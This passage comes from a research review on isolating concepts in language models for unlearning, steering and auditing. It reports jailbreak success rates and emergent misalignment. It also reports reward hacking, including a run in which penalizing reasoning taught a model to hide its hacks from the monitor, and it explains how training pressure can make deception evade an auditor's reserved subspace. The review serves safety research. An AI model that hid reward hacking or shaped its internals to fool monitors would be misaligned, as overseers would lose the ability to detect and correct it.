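| AlphaEdit | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 | 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 | 0.911 |

MemFlex and OracleGrad look the same in the first three columns, although only one of them changed the right weights. To tell them apart, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models to answer questions about other invented people, then asked up to 200 times about each person who should have been forgotten. This attack recovered many of the email addresses after unlearning with MemFlex and AlphaEdit, and the fewest after OracleGrad. For phone and license numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, even though its location score was barely above chance.

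OracleGrad's high location score follows from its design. The comparison also lacks the control used by Lee and colleagues, which here would mean confining OracleGrad to a random 15% of weights. Without that control, the benefit of the right location can't be separated from the benefit of a different loss function or of changing fewer weights.

The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Editing the right location makes little difference when removal is judged only by the model's outputs, because weights elsewhere can cancel what the original ones contribute. The location seems to matter once someone rephrases the question or retrains the model. Guo and colleagues found that editing the right location helped on rephrased questions in several editing tasks, covering both sets of facts. The evidence on retraining is more limited, since it comes from one of those tasks and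 from the LACUNA comparison, which lacked a full control.

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Boglioni and colleagues separated the target facts from other knowledge. The weights they chose had already learned other things, and in LACUNA those weights kept learning from ordinary text. The location was nearly complete but not exclusive, in the senses defined earlier, so a different experiment is needed to show what exclusivity adds.

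### Does it help if the knowledge is less entangled?

Researchers had long assumed that knowledge is harder to remove when it shares representations with knowledge the model should keep. Earlier tests varied the data or the unlearning method, which changes other things besides how much the representations overlap. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) kept the data and the method fixed and varied the model.

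They trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using the design that Shilov and colleagues had used to remove biology. Each model used Selective Gradient Masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of its training steps, and ordinary training for any steps before that. Spreading the masked steps evenly over training would have made the models too similar, because absorption separates biology even when masking is rare. The researchers used masking only to vary how entangled biology was with other subjects, and never deleted the neurons reserved for biology.

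To check that this had worked, they took 1,024 text samples from each pair of domains and averaged the final-layer activations over each text, which gives one point per text. Three measures then compared the two clouds of points:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between them.
- Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into a space where any difference between the two distributions shifts their averages, and measures that shift.
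- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random directions and measures how far the points of one would have to move to match the other.

All three showed biology moving away from the other subjects as the share of masked steps grew. The biggest jump came between 40% and 60%, which split the models into three that were more entangled and three that were less. Medicine, chemistry and earth science, which masking treated like any other harmless subject, also moved away from the rest, but only a quarter to a third as much. The researchers suspect absorption, because articles on these subjects contain unlabeled biology.

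They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without giving the methods any information about how the model had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology, especially on tokens the model predicts confidently, while lowering it on retained text. Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains on retained text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting values. The third method was RMU. They ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting.

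The table compares the damage to retained subjects in the ordinary model with the damage in the least entangled models. The comparison is at equal forgetting, meaning that each model's loss on biology has risen by 0.4, so the probability of the correct next token has typically fallen by about a third.

| Method | How much more damage the ordinary model suffered | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | The two groups of models are clearly apart |
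| WDR | About 1.3 times | Standard errors overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times | Damage was tiny in every model; the 20% model did unexpectedly well |

WDR may have gained least because its loss never uses biology text, so it cannot directly exploit the separation. For medicine, chemistry and earth science, which none of the methods was meant to protect, the advantage was again about fourfold under WGA. It was small under WDR, and there was no clear order under RMU.

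All six models saw the same text and faced the same unlearning methods, so the differences must come from the models themselves. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. Location is an obvious candidate, because masking concentrates biology in the reserved parameters as well as moving its representations apart. But location alone is an unlikely explanation, because it had no measurable effect on the same kind of trade-off in experiments by Lee and colleagues.

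The models also differed in how well they did at biology before any deletion. In the original Wikipedia experiment, the model trained with masking throughout was already poor at it. A rise of 0.4 from a worse starting point is a different amount of forgetting, and it is unclear which models this favors. Each level of masking also had only one pretrained model. The five seeds repeated only the unlearning, so the error bars leave out any variation between pretraining runs.

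The experiment measured how much unlearning damaged the rest of the model, but did not test whether the biology knowledge would come back. Better separation could even make it easier for RMU to hide the knowledge without removing it. If the model's activations on biology texts form a separate cluster, RMU can learn to recognize and scramble them, with little harm to performance on other text and most of the knowledge still in place. The strong resistance to relearning that Shilov and colleagues reported came from deleting the reserved weights, so RMU might not do as well on the same model.

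### When the knowledge can't be separated

The WMDP benchmark, which accompanied RMU, tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), it has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Much of this material is also ordinary science. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) compared the biology questions with harmless virology exam questions inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the activations for each question were projected onto the two directions of greatest variation, 43% of the virology questions fell within the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. Projecting from 5,120 dimensions to two will exaggerate the overlap, since points that are far apart in the full space can coincide in the projection. The overlap is still consistent with the difficulty of removing cybersecurity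 knowledge with GRAM.

The proposed method, Token Inoculation, leaves the knowledge in the model and controls when the model uses it. First, the model continues pretraining on biology papers in which a special token precedes each hazardous sentence. An automated score selects these sentences by how closely their wording resembles laboratory manipulation rather than clinical medicine, and it marked about 40% of the sentences in the papers. Second, the model learns to answer 2,000 hazardous questions when the token comes just before the answer, and to refuse 500 of the same questions when the token is absent. The provider then serves the model without the token.

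The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The ordinary questions cover biology, virology and nontechnical subjects. For the last two columns, the models wrote free-form answers instead of choosing an option, and three language models judged whether each answer to a hazardous question contained usable details. An answer was counted if at least one judge decided that it did.

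| Method | Hazardous questions right | Ordinary questions right | Harmless virology refused | Usable hazardous details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 30.1% | 6.9% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% | 48.2% | 3.5% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0% | 13.8% |

Refusals count as wrong answers, so a score can fall below the 25% expected from guessing. RMU comes close to Token Inoculation on the multiple-choice questions, but they differ more clearly in the free-form answers. RMU almost never refused a hazardous question and got 91% of them wrong, yet a wrong answer about a pathogen can still include a working procedure. On the 142 most dangerous questions, the judges found usable details in 38.7% of RMU's answers and 8.5% of Token Inoculation's. Refusal training alone was safer, at 2.8%, but made the model far less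 useful.

The method also has a considerable drawback, because the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refuses nearly a third of harmless virology questions. That model was still one of the better cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on hazardous questions fell only to 30.2%, while accuracy on ordinary ones dropped from 71.9% to 56.2%.

This method does not remove the hazardous knowledge from the model. When the provider supplied the token, the Qwen model answered 80.4% of the hazardous questions correctly, slightly more than the original. A provider could use the token to give vetted biologists access, as it could with a GRAM module. Ordinary users can't get the same access by typing the token into a question, since the model then refused slightly more often (88.8% of the time, up from 86.3%). But anyone who holds the weights can place the token where the provider would, so Lee, Han and Yun restrict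 their claims to models that stay on the provider's servers. A developer who wants to publish the weights still has to delete the knowledge or never train it in.

Lee, Han and Yun also argue that removal is the wrong goal, because a model refuses more precisely when it retains the knowledge it must withhold. They varied the share of correct answers among the 2,000 hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only hazardous questions (rank correlation 0.54). But the models with less knowledge were trained on up to 70% wrong answers, which could blur the line between dangerous and harmless questions in a way that simply lacking the knowledge would not. The experiment included no model that had never learned the material, which is what filtering or deleting a module is meant to produce.

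## Does isolation make steering more reliable?

Like Token Inoculation, steering controls a model's behavior without removing knowledge from the model, but steering needs no retraining. It works only if pushing along the chosen direction has the intended effect and few others.

Developers usually get the direction from a mean difference, as with the refusal direction in the first section. For activations h⁺ from texts that show a concept and h⁻ from texts that don't, it is

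w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻).

The result, w, contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. Suppose all the positive examples and none of the negative ones are deceptive, and that 70% of the positive examples and 30% of the negative ones use formal language. If d is the direction for deception and f the direction for formality, then w = d + 0.4f. Steering along w to increase deception also makes the text more formal, even if d and f are perpendicular, so low overlap between features doesn't correct for poorly chosen examples. A developer who had reserved d before training could steer along it without estimating it, although the training labels might have mixed up the same two features.

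### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each model had to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0. An answer rated 1 for the concept and 2 for both instruction-following and fluency scores 1.5.

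The table gives average scores and each method's AUC for detecting the concept in text. ReFT-r1, a method from the same paper, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Steering score | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
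| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

A method would average 0.239 if about one answer in six scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept and picked the best one using a separate half of the instructions, so a poor choice of strength doesn't explain the weak result. Greater strength always made the models worse at following instructions.

Mean-difference vectors and probes detected the concepts about equally well, but the probes were much worse at steering. An old criticism of probes is that they may detect information the model doesn't use. The same problem limits steering with isolated concepts. If a penalty moves a concept to a chosen direction but later layers don't use that direction, pushing along it will still have little effect.

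AxBench, from early 2025, tests only whether a method can add a concept, whereas safety work often needs to suppress one. Many of its concepts are also close to single words, because they come from automatically generated labels for autoencoder features. Newer work still reports problems. According to *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, methods that borrow strong training objectives from fine-tuning tend to overfit, often underperform and sometimes produce unnatural text. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla checked whether steering vectors for 950 concepts correspond to the autoencoder features for the same concepts in Gemma 2 2B. In every combination of four methods and five layers, the matching feature ranked in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Either the vectors work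 through something other than those features, or the feature labels are unreliable.

Some concepts respond much better to steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.3 70B that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. A vector for honesty, taken from the model before this fine-tuning, raised the fine-tuned model's honesty score on MASK from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, well above the original model's 56.3%. But it only partly corrected the related problem of misalignment, reducing the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

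### Making the model name the harmful concept

Steering and similar edits can also fail when a harmful request comes in an unfamiliar form. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used LoFiT, which adds learned vectors to the outputs of attention heads, to train Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests. Plain harmful requests then succeeded only 2.5% of the time, but jailbreaks, which disguise such requests as role-play, code or ciphers, succeeded 44.9% of the time on average. Their paper, *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 as *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*.

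Yang and colleagues blame the geometry of the activations. A linear edit removes all linear information about a label from the activations if it removes their covariance with the label. For a yes-or-no label such as "harmful", that covariance is proportional to the difference between the two groups' mean activations, so deleting one direction is enough. But the information can also be nonlinear. Suppose two coordinates each take the value 1 or −1 equally often and independently, and a request is harmful when their signs match. Harmful and harmless requests then both average zero on each coordinate, so linear erasure has nothing to delete, even though multiplying the coordinates identifies every harmful request. Deleting either coordinate would hide which requests are harmful, but it would also remove a distinction the model may need for harmless ones.

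The 2025 version of the paper goes further, with a theorem that any edit making activations independent of harmfulness distorts them more than replacing every vector with the overall average. The theorem is false as stated. Suppose one coordinate encodes harmfulness and an independent one encodes the topic, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Setting the first to zero removes harmfulness and keeps the topic intact, with a mean squared distortion of 1, compared with 2 for replacing everything with the average. The proof fails because the edited vector can still be correlated with the original. Harmfulness is, in effect, perfectly isolated in this counterexample, so the argument still supports the narrower claim that erasure causes substantial distortion when harmful and harmless concepts are entangled.

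The proposed remedy, concept concentration, changes the training data. GPT-4o rewrote the responses to 10,000 harmful and 60,000 helpful requests in a fixed format, in which the model reasons about the request, lists the concepts involved, checks whether any of them is unsafe, states whether it will refuse, and then responds. For a question about evading the police, for example, the list includes "evading law enforcement". Yang and colleagues trained the same kinds of edits on this data.

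The table shows how often attacks succeeded. ReFT edits the hidden states directly, and SRG is an alternative set of training data that teaches the model to reason about safety guidelines.

| Method and training data | Llama, plain requests | Llama, jailbreaks | Qwen, plain requests | Qwen, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT, ordinary | 6.0% | 44.3% | 6.5% | 39.5% |
| ReFT, concept concentration | 0.7% | 22.4% | 2.7% | 20.6% |
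| LoFiT, ordinary | 2.5% | 44.9% | 6.0% | 40.0% |
| LoFiT, SRG | 0.0% | 17.1% | 0.0% | 18.6% |
| LoFiT, concept concentration | 0.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 16.9% |

The gains had few downsides. With LoFiT, the Llama model's average score on mathematics and programming tests rose slightly, from 43.6% to 44.3%, and the Qwen model refused 21.2% of harmless requests instead of 32.8%. However, jailbreaks that wrap the request in code still succeeded 36% of the time against the Llama model.

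Most of the improvement probably comes from the extra supervision. With LoFiT, SRG's reasoning data produced 81% of the reduction in successful jailbreaks on Llama and 93% on Qwen. The model also writes its verdict before it answers. Once it has written that a request involves extortion, it is more likely to refuse, even if its activations don't separate harmful concepts any better.

Another experiment replaced the specific concepts in the training data with a generic one, such as "violation of ethical guidelines". Jailbreaks then succeeded about 17 percentage points more often on average. Specific labels therefore help, but they may do so by teaching the model more, without improving how well it isolates the concept.

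The direct evidence that the new training concentrates harmfulness in one direction is limited to two-dimensional plots, in which harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart after training. Yang and colleagues also derive this concentration, but their derivation concerns covariance with a yes-or-no label. That covariance is a single vector in any model, however entangled, so the result can't rule out the nonlinear traces that motivated the method.

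### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Developers can also use a known direction while they train a model. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to stop a model from learning an unwanted lesson from its training data. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the unwanted subspace, the method replaces the activations h at chosen layers with

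h' = h − UUᵀh

during fine-tuning. Anything the model writes into the subspace is lost before later layers can use it, so it can't lower the loss, and training has no reason to strengthen it.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this operation on Qwen2.5-14B. To find the subspace, Nadaf had the model read identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker, which avoids much of the confounding that affects ordinary mean differences. The subspaces from four unrelated domains, including programming and sports, overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

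Fine-tuning on bad advice in one domain made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing the subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Timing also mattered in Enkhbayar's insecure-code experiment.

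However, the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.902 to zero. This score isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, but the subspace may well have contained both the narrow behavior and the broad one. Nadaf also tried removing the part of the gradient that would train the weights to write into the subspace, but misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Restricting which directions the weights can write to evidently isn't enough to restrict what the activations represent, possibly because later layers converted other changes into activity along the subspace.

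Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used a milder constraint in *BLOCK-EM*. They found 20 autoencoder features in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and repair misalignment when steered. During fine-tuning, they penalized a feature only when it moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. This reduced broad misalignment by 93% across six kinds of bad training data, and the model followed its narrow training only about 4% less often. Penalizing random features had little or no such effect.

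With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties, and freezing all the layers after the penalized one didn't prevent this. Restoring the original activations at the penalized layer as the model wrote each token eliminated the misalignment again, so the signal was still passing through that layer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then found new features there that could steer the behavior, so the original set of 20 had evidently been incomplete. Adding the new features to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

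These methods depend on both conditions for isolation. If the removed subspace is incomplete, training can eventually take another route, as it did here. If the subspace isn't exclusive, the model can't learn some things the developer wanted it to learn, as may have happened in Nadaf's experiment.

### Supplying a direction during fine-tuning

Preventative steering adds a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are differences in mean activations for character traits such as evil, sycophancy or hallucination. To get a vector for evil, they compare the model's responses under a system prompt that asks for evil behavior with those under one that asks for helpfulness.

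A simple model shows why this can work. Let t be the amount of a trait that best fits the training data, m the amount the weights supply and α the amount the vector supplies. If the loss is ½(m + α − t)², training moves m to

m = t − α.

Without steering, the weights learn the whole trait. If α = t, they have nothing to learn, and removing the vector leaves a model without the trait. A negative α, which steers away from the trait during training, makes the weights learn more of it to compensate. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt where this happened. Steering away from a bad persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, though the experiment had only one run per condition.

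*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tests preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B, using insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. It compares steering with inoculation prompting and with mixing in 5% ordinary instruction data, made up of examples that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did. The table gives simple averages over the four datasets. A selective method should prevent broad misalignment but still let the model learn the narrow task.

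| Defense | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Misaligned on the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Selected ordinary data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Preventative steering nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but it also suppressed the narrow behavior on three of the four datasets. Training on the selected data worked almost as well without intervening on the model's activations, though the model's answers were less coherent. In their own comparison, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that penalizing selected features balanced preventing misalignment and learning the task better than preventative steering did.

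Steering during training failed with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With an evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the vector's strength. The vector disrupted the attempts the model had to learn from, which may explain why the results differed from those of supervised fine-tuning.

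The method assumes that the vector represents little besides the target trait. As with any steering vector, adding it at strength α also shifts activations by αc along the direction of a related trait, where c is the cosine similarity between the two directions. The weights therefore learn αc less of the related trait, and the model is left with that shortfall once the vector is removed.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) reported side effects of this kind in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination while adding the hallucination vector at various strengths. They measured attack success, the share of harmful requests from a standard benchmark that the model complied with.

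| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, full strength | Hallucination score, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Fine-tuning without steering had raised trait scores to 89–100%, so the vector changed refusals much more than hallucination. The vector's overlap with a tendency to comply could explain this. Part of the effect may also have come from restoring refusals that the hallucination data had eroded.

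The change happened to make these models safer, but side effects can also reduce safety. With a sycophancy vector, attack success on the Llama model rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed in any of the experiments, so a developer who measured only those would have missed the problem. Each figure comes from a single run.

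### Isolation or extra supervision?

All three training methods start from an ordinary model. Concept ablation and preventative steering take their directions from that model, so they rely on whatever separation it already has. The controls with random subspaces and random features show that the benefit depends on choosing the right directions, not merely on constraining the model. But finding those directions also takes supervision, either from contrasting prompts or from a deliberately misaligned model. The selected ordinary data reduced misalignment by a similar amount with supervision alone.

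The side effects are the best argument that isolation would help. Under the simple model, if training reduced the cosine between hallucination and compliance from 0.1 to 0.02, the unintended change would fall to a fifth of its size. Isolation would not help when a concept has little influence on the output, or when the contrast used to find its direction is poor. Nadaf's results also suggest that some traits can be steered strongly without extra isolation. Adding the reckless-speaker subspace to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while random vectors had no effect.

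Models with deliberately isolated concepts provide little evidence so far on whether isolation makes steering more reliable. Fraser and Wielopolski could suppress red in a color autoencoder without affecting other colors, and Cloud and colleagues could make a language model write about California by raising one coordinate. Neither team steered the same concept in an ordinary model for comparison.

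None of these studies compares steering for one concept in an isolated model and an ordinary model of equal quality. To do so, researchers would need to train both models on the same text and match their general performance. They would then measure how far steering shifts the concept for a given loss in instruction-following, how much related concepts move, and whether the effect carries over to unfamiliar prompts. In the isolated model, they could try both the reserved direction and a mean difference, to separate the benefit of knowing the location from the benefit of lower overlap. They would also need a third model trained with the same labels but without isolation, for instance by adding a task of predicting the labels, to measure the effect of supervision alone.

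An easy first test would use the six Wikipedia models that Wybitul and colleagues trained, in which biology is entangled to different degrees. Researchers could steer each model toward biology and measure how much this also affects chemistry and medicine.

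## Does isolation help auditors, or does it make evasion easier?

Steering changes the activations along a concept's direction, whereas an auditor mostly reads them. In an ordinary model, the auditor first has to train a probe to find the direction, and deception probes often fail on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. In a model trained for isolation, the auditor already knows where to look. If the feature is isolated in a subspace, the auditor can track activity there. If it is isolated in a removable module, the auditor can also run the model with and without the module and compare the results.

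### A module as an alarm

Such a comparison could be quite sensitive. For each token of an answer that the model has already written, the auditor calculates the token's probability with the module on (p_on) and with it off (p_off), then adds up

ln p_on − ln p_off

over the whole answer. Suppose the module makes each token of a 200-token answer just 5% more likely. The answer as a whole is then 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times as likely with the module on. A module that had picked up some general fluency would raise the score of harmless answers too, so the auditor would need to know their usual score. The main tests of GRAM and GRAFT switched modules off or deleted them rather than using them as alarms, so it is uncertain how well this would work.

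A module can also supply examples of the behavior. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* includes a diagnostic configuration with only the forget adapter on. By the end of training on the arithmetic puzzle, all the learned reward hacking was in that adapter. An auditor could sample from this configuration to see what the developer is about to delete, and use the samples to build better monitors.

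Deception is probably rare, so the reserved part works as an alarm only if it is almost never active when the model isn't deceiving its user. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and the reserved part is active in 99% of those and in 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, the auditor would get 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If better isolation cut the false alarm rate to 0.01%, there would be only about 100 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be real.

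A developer can't monitor a module in a model it has been deleted from, and if the behavior still occurs, it comes from some other part of the model. A developer who wants both deletion and monitoring could deploy the edited model, keep the complete one in-house, and monitor the module while the complete model processes the deployed model's transcripts.

### What an inactive subspace doesn't prove

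An inactive reserved subspace proves little unless isolation is complete. Ideally, the auditor would have a proof that nothing of the feature remains outside that subspace. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) provides such a proof, but only for linear probes.

A linear probe predicts a label from the activations x as b + Wx. *LEACE* proves that no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every label. This holds for every loss that is convex in the prediction, including cross-entropy, the usual choice for training classifiers.

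Half of the proof is short. Because the probe is linear, its average prediction over all examples with a given label equals its prediction at their average activation vector. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over those examples is at least the loss of that average prediction. So if every label has the same average activation vector, the probe can do no better than making the same prediction for every example.

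To erase a concept from linear probes, it is enough to make the averages equal. For a yes-or-no label, let δ be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ has an inverse, the general formula in *LEACE* reduces to

x' = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Ordinary ablation along δ also makes the averages equal, but it usually changes the activations more than necessary. *LEACE* makes the smallest mean squared change of any edit of the form Px + b that equalizes the averages. In a plane where δ = (1, 1) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 9 and 1, the mean squared change is 5 for ordinary ablation around the average and 1.8 for *LEACE*. *LEACE* changes the activations less because it estimates the concept mainly from the less variable coordinate, which contains less unrelated information.

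The guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear readers, as the earlier example of harmful requests showed, and even a single coordinate can hide a concept from linear probes. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for honest answers, while for deceptive answers it is −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. Yet the rule "deceptive if not 0" is always right, and a network can compute it with only two rectifiers, one for each sign. Even a simple cutoff at −0.5 classifies 83% of a balanced sample correctly, which is consistent with the theorem because accuracy is not a convex loss and so isn't covered.

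The guarantee also applies only to the layer and the kind of data used to calculate the edit. *LEACE* includes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which repeats the edit at every layer in turn. The theorem is most useful to auditors for finding failures of isolation. If average activations outside the reserved subspace differ between deceptive and honest examples, some trace of the distinction remains there, but a nonlinear trace may remain even when the averages match.

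Training a network to defeat a particular classifier provides even less assurance. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg trained text encoders to defeat a classifier that was trained alongside them to predict demographic attributes of a text's author from the encoding. That classifier ended up near chance, but new classifiers trained on the finished encodings could still recover the attributes. The certificate decoders that Cloud and colleagues used on handwritten digits avoid this problem because their gradients never reach the encoder, so it can't learn to defeat them.

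### When training rewards hiding

Models can learn to pass a monitor while keeping the behavior it was meant to detect. Whether training encourages this depends on how the developer uses the monitor's output.

In the earlier example of a reward penalty, a hack earns 1 − dP on average, where d is the probability that the monitor catches it and P is the penalty. That example treated d as fixed, but training can change it. With P = 2, a hack the monitor catches 90% of the time earns −0.8 on average, while one it catches 10% of the time earns 0.8. The model can raise its reward either by hacking less or by hacking in ways the monitor misses. A larger penalty strengthens both incentives, and the outcome depends on which change is easier to learn.

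Google measured something like this in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

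The 61% drop is in word counts, so it is a poor measure of how many openly discussed hacks disappeared. Features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. If hacks increased at the same rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. In a comparable run after Google had removed access to the reasoning, the terms stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

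Gradient routing doesn't create this incentive, because the monitor only determines which parameters learn from a hack. That probably helps explain why GRAFT left less hacking than a reward penalty did. The monitor's errors still affect the deployed model, though. The retain adapter never learns from a flagged hack on the target task, so any hacking it learns there must come from hacks the monitor missed. This selection effect makes the monitor that supplied the labels a poor test of the finished model, because the hacks most likely to survive are the ones it can't detect.

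### Where anchoring penalties belong

Fraser and Wielopolski's activation penalties add a term to the loss that depends on the model's internal values. With the anchor penalty, the model lowers its loss on an example labeled as deceptive by making deception easier to read. The anchor penalty therefore only superficially resembles a penalty on what a monitor reads.

The repulsive penalties have the opposite effect, because when labelers miss deception, the penalties push it out of the reserved subspace. If an auditor's alarm reads that subspace, training penalizes the activations that would trigger the alarm. Steerling-8B's concept loss similarly pushes down a concept's activation on text that wrongly lacks the concept's label.

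The danger depends on timing. Repulsion is strongest early in pretraining, when the model is trained to predict text and deceiving anyone wouldn't improve its score. Keeping repulsion on during reinforcement learning would be much riskier, because successful deception can raise the reward and repulsion would favor deception that doesn't activate the subspace. A developer could avoid the greatest danger by stopping repulsion before reinforcement learning begins, although later training might then move the concept.

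Attraction has a milder weakness. If later layers don't use the reserved subspace, it would still detect deception in examples like the labeled ones, but it would play no part in producing deception. A developer who saw it work on labeled data could easily miss this.

### Should developers use internals in training at all?

Some researchers think developers should not train on a model's internals. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two of the best-known warnings against such training, then makes a conditional case for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or the technique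 they use to analyze that method.

The rule exists mainly because developers need a test that training hasn't influenced. If a model misbehaves less after training on its outputs, an auditor can still examine its reasoning and activations to see whether the improvement is real. If the developer has also trained on the activations, a good result may only mean that the detector has stopped working. Another worry is the burden of proof. When a technique appears to stop reward hacking and no independent detector shows otherwise, a developer under commercial pressure has little reason to give it up.

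On the other hand, training on outputs also optimizes an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants. Some goals are easier to specify with access to the model's internals, such as having the model behave well for reasons other than recognizing a test. Training that breaks one interpretability technique also doesn't necessarily break the others.

Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in the question, defends such training in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. It accepts that the naive version fails, because when a developer trains a model directly against a probe for an unwanted behavior, the probe stops working and the behavior remains. Goodfire also concedes that just removing an unwanted direction from the gradient eventually fails, which fits Nadaf's finding that a restriction of this kind hardly reduced misalignment. It proposes to avoid working against gradient descent,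 and instead to break each update into components and choose which ones the model learns. For example, training on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang has two components, since it teaches a model both mathematics and the slang.

Goodfire's best evidence is a project to reduce hallucinations, in which a probe running on a frozen copy of the original model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Goodfire says this setup kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations when applied to the trained model.

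The probe reads the frozen copy's activations, so the model in training can affect the reading only through the text it writes, not by changing its own internal representations. The result therefore supports a design that removes most of the pressure on the trained model's activations, but gives much less support for penalizing those activations directly. A hallucinating model can also earn its reward by admitting that it doesn't know, whereas a model that gains by deceiving might have no equally rewarding honest alternative.

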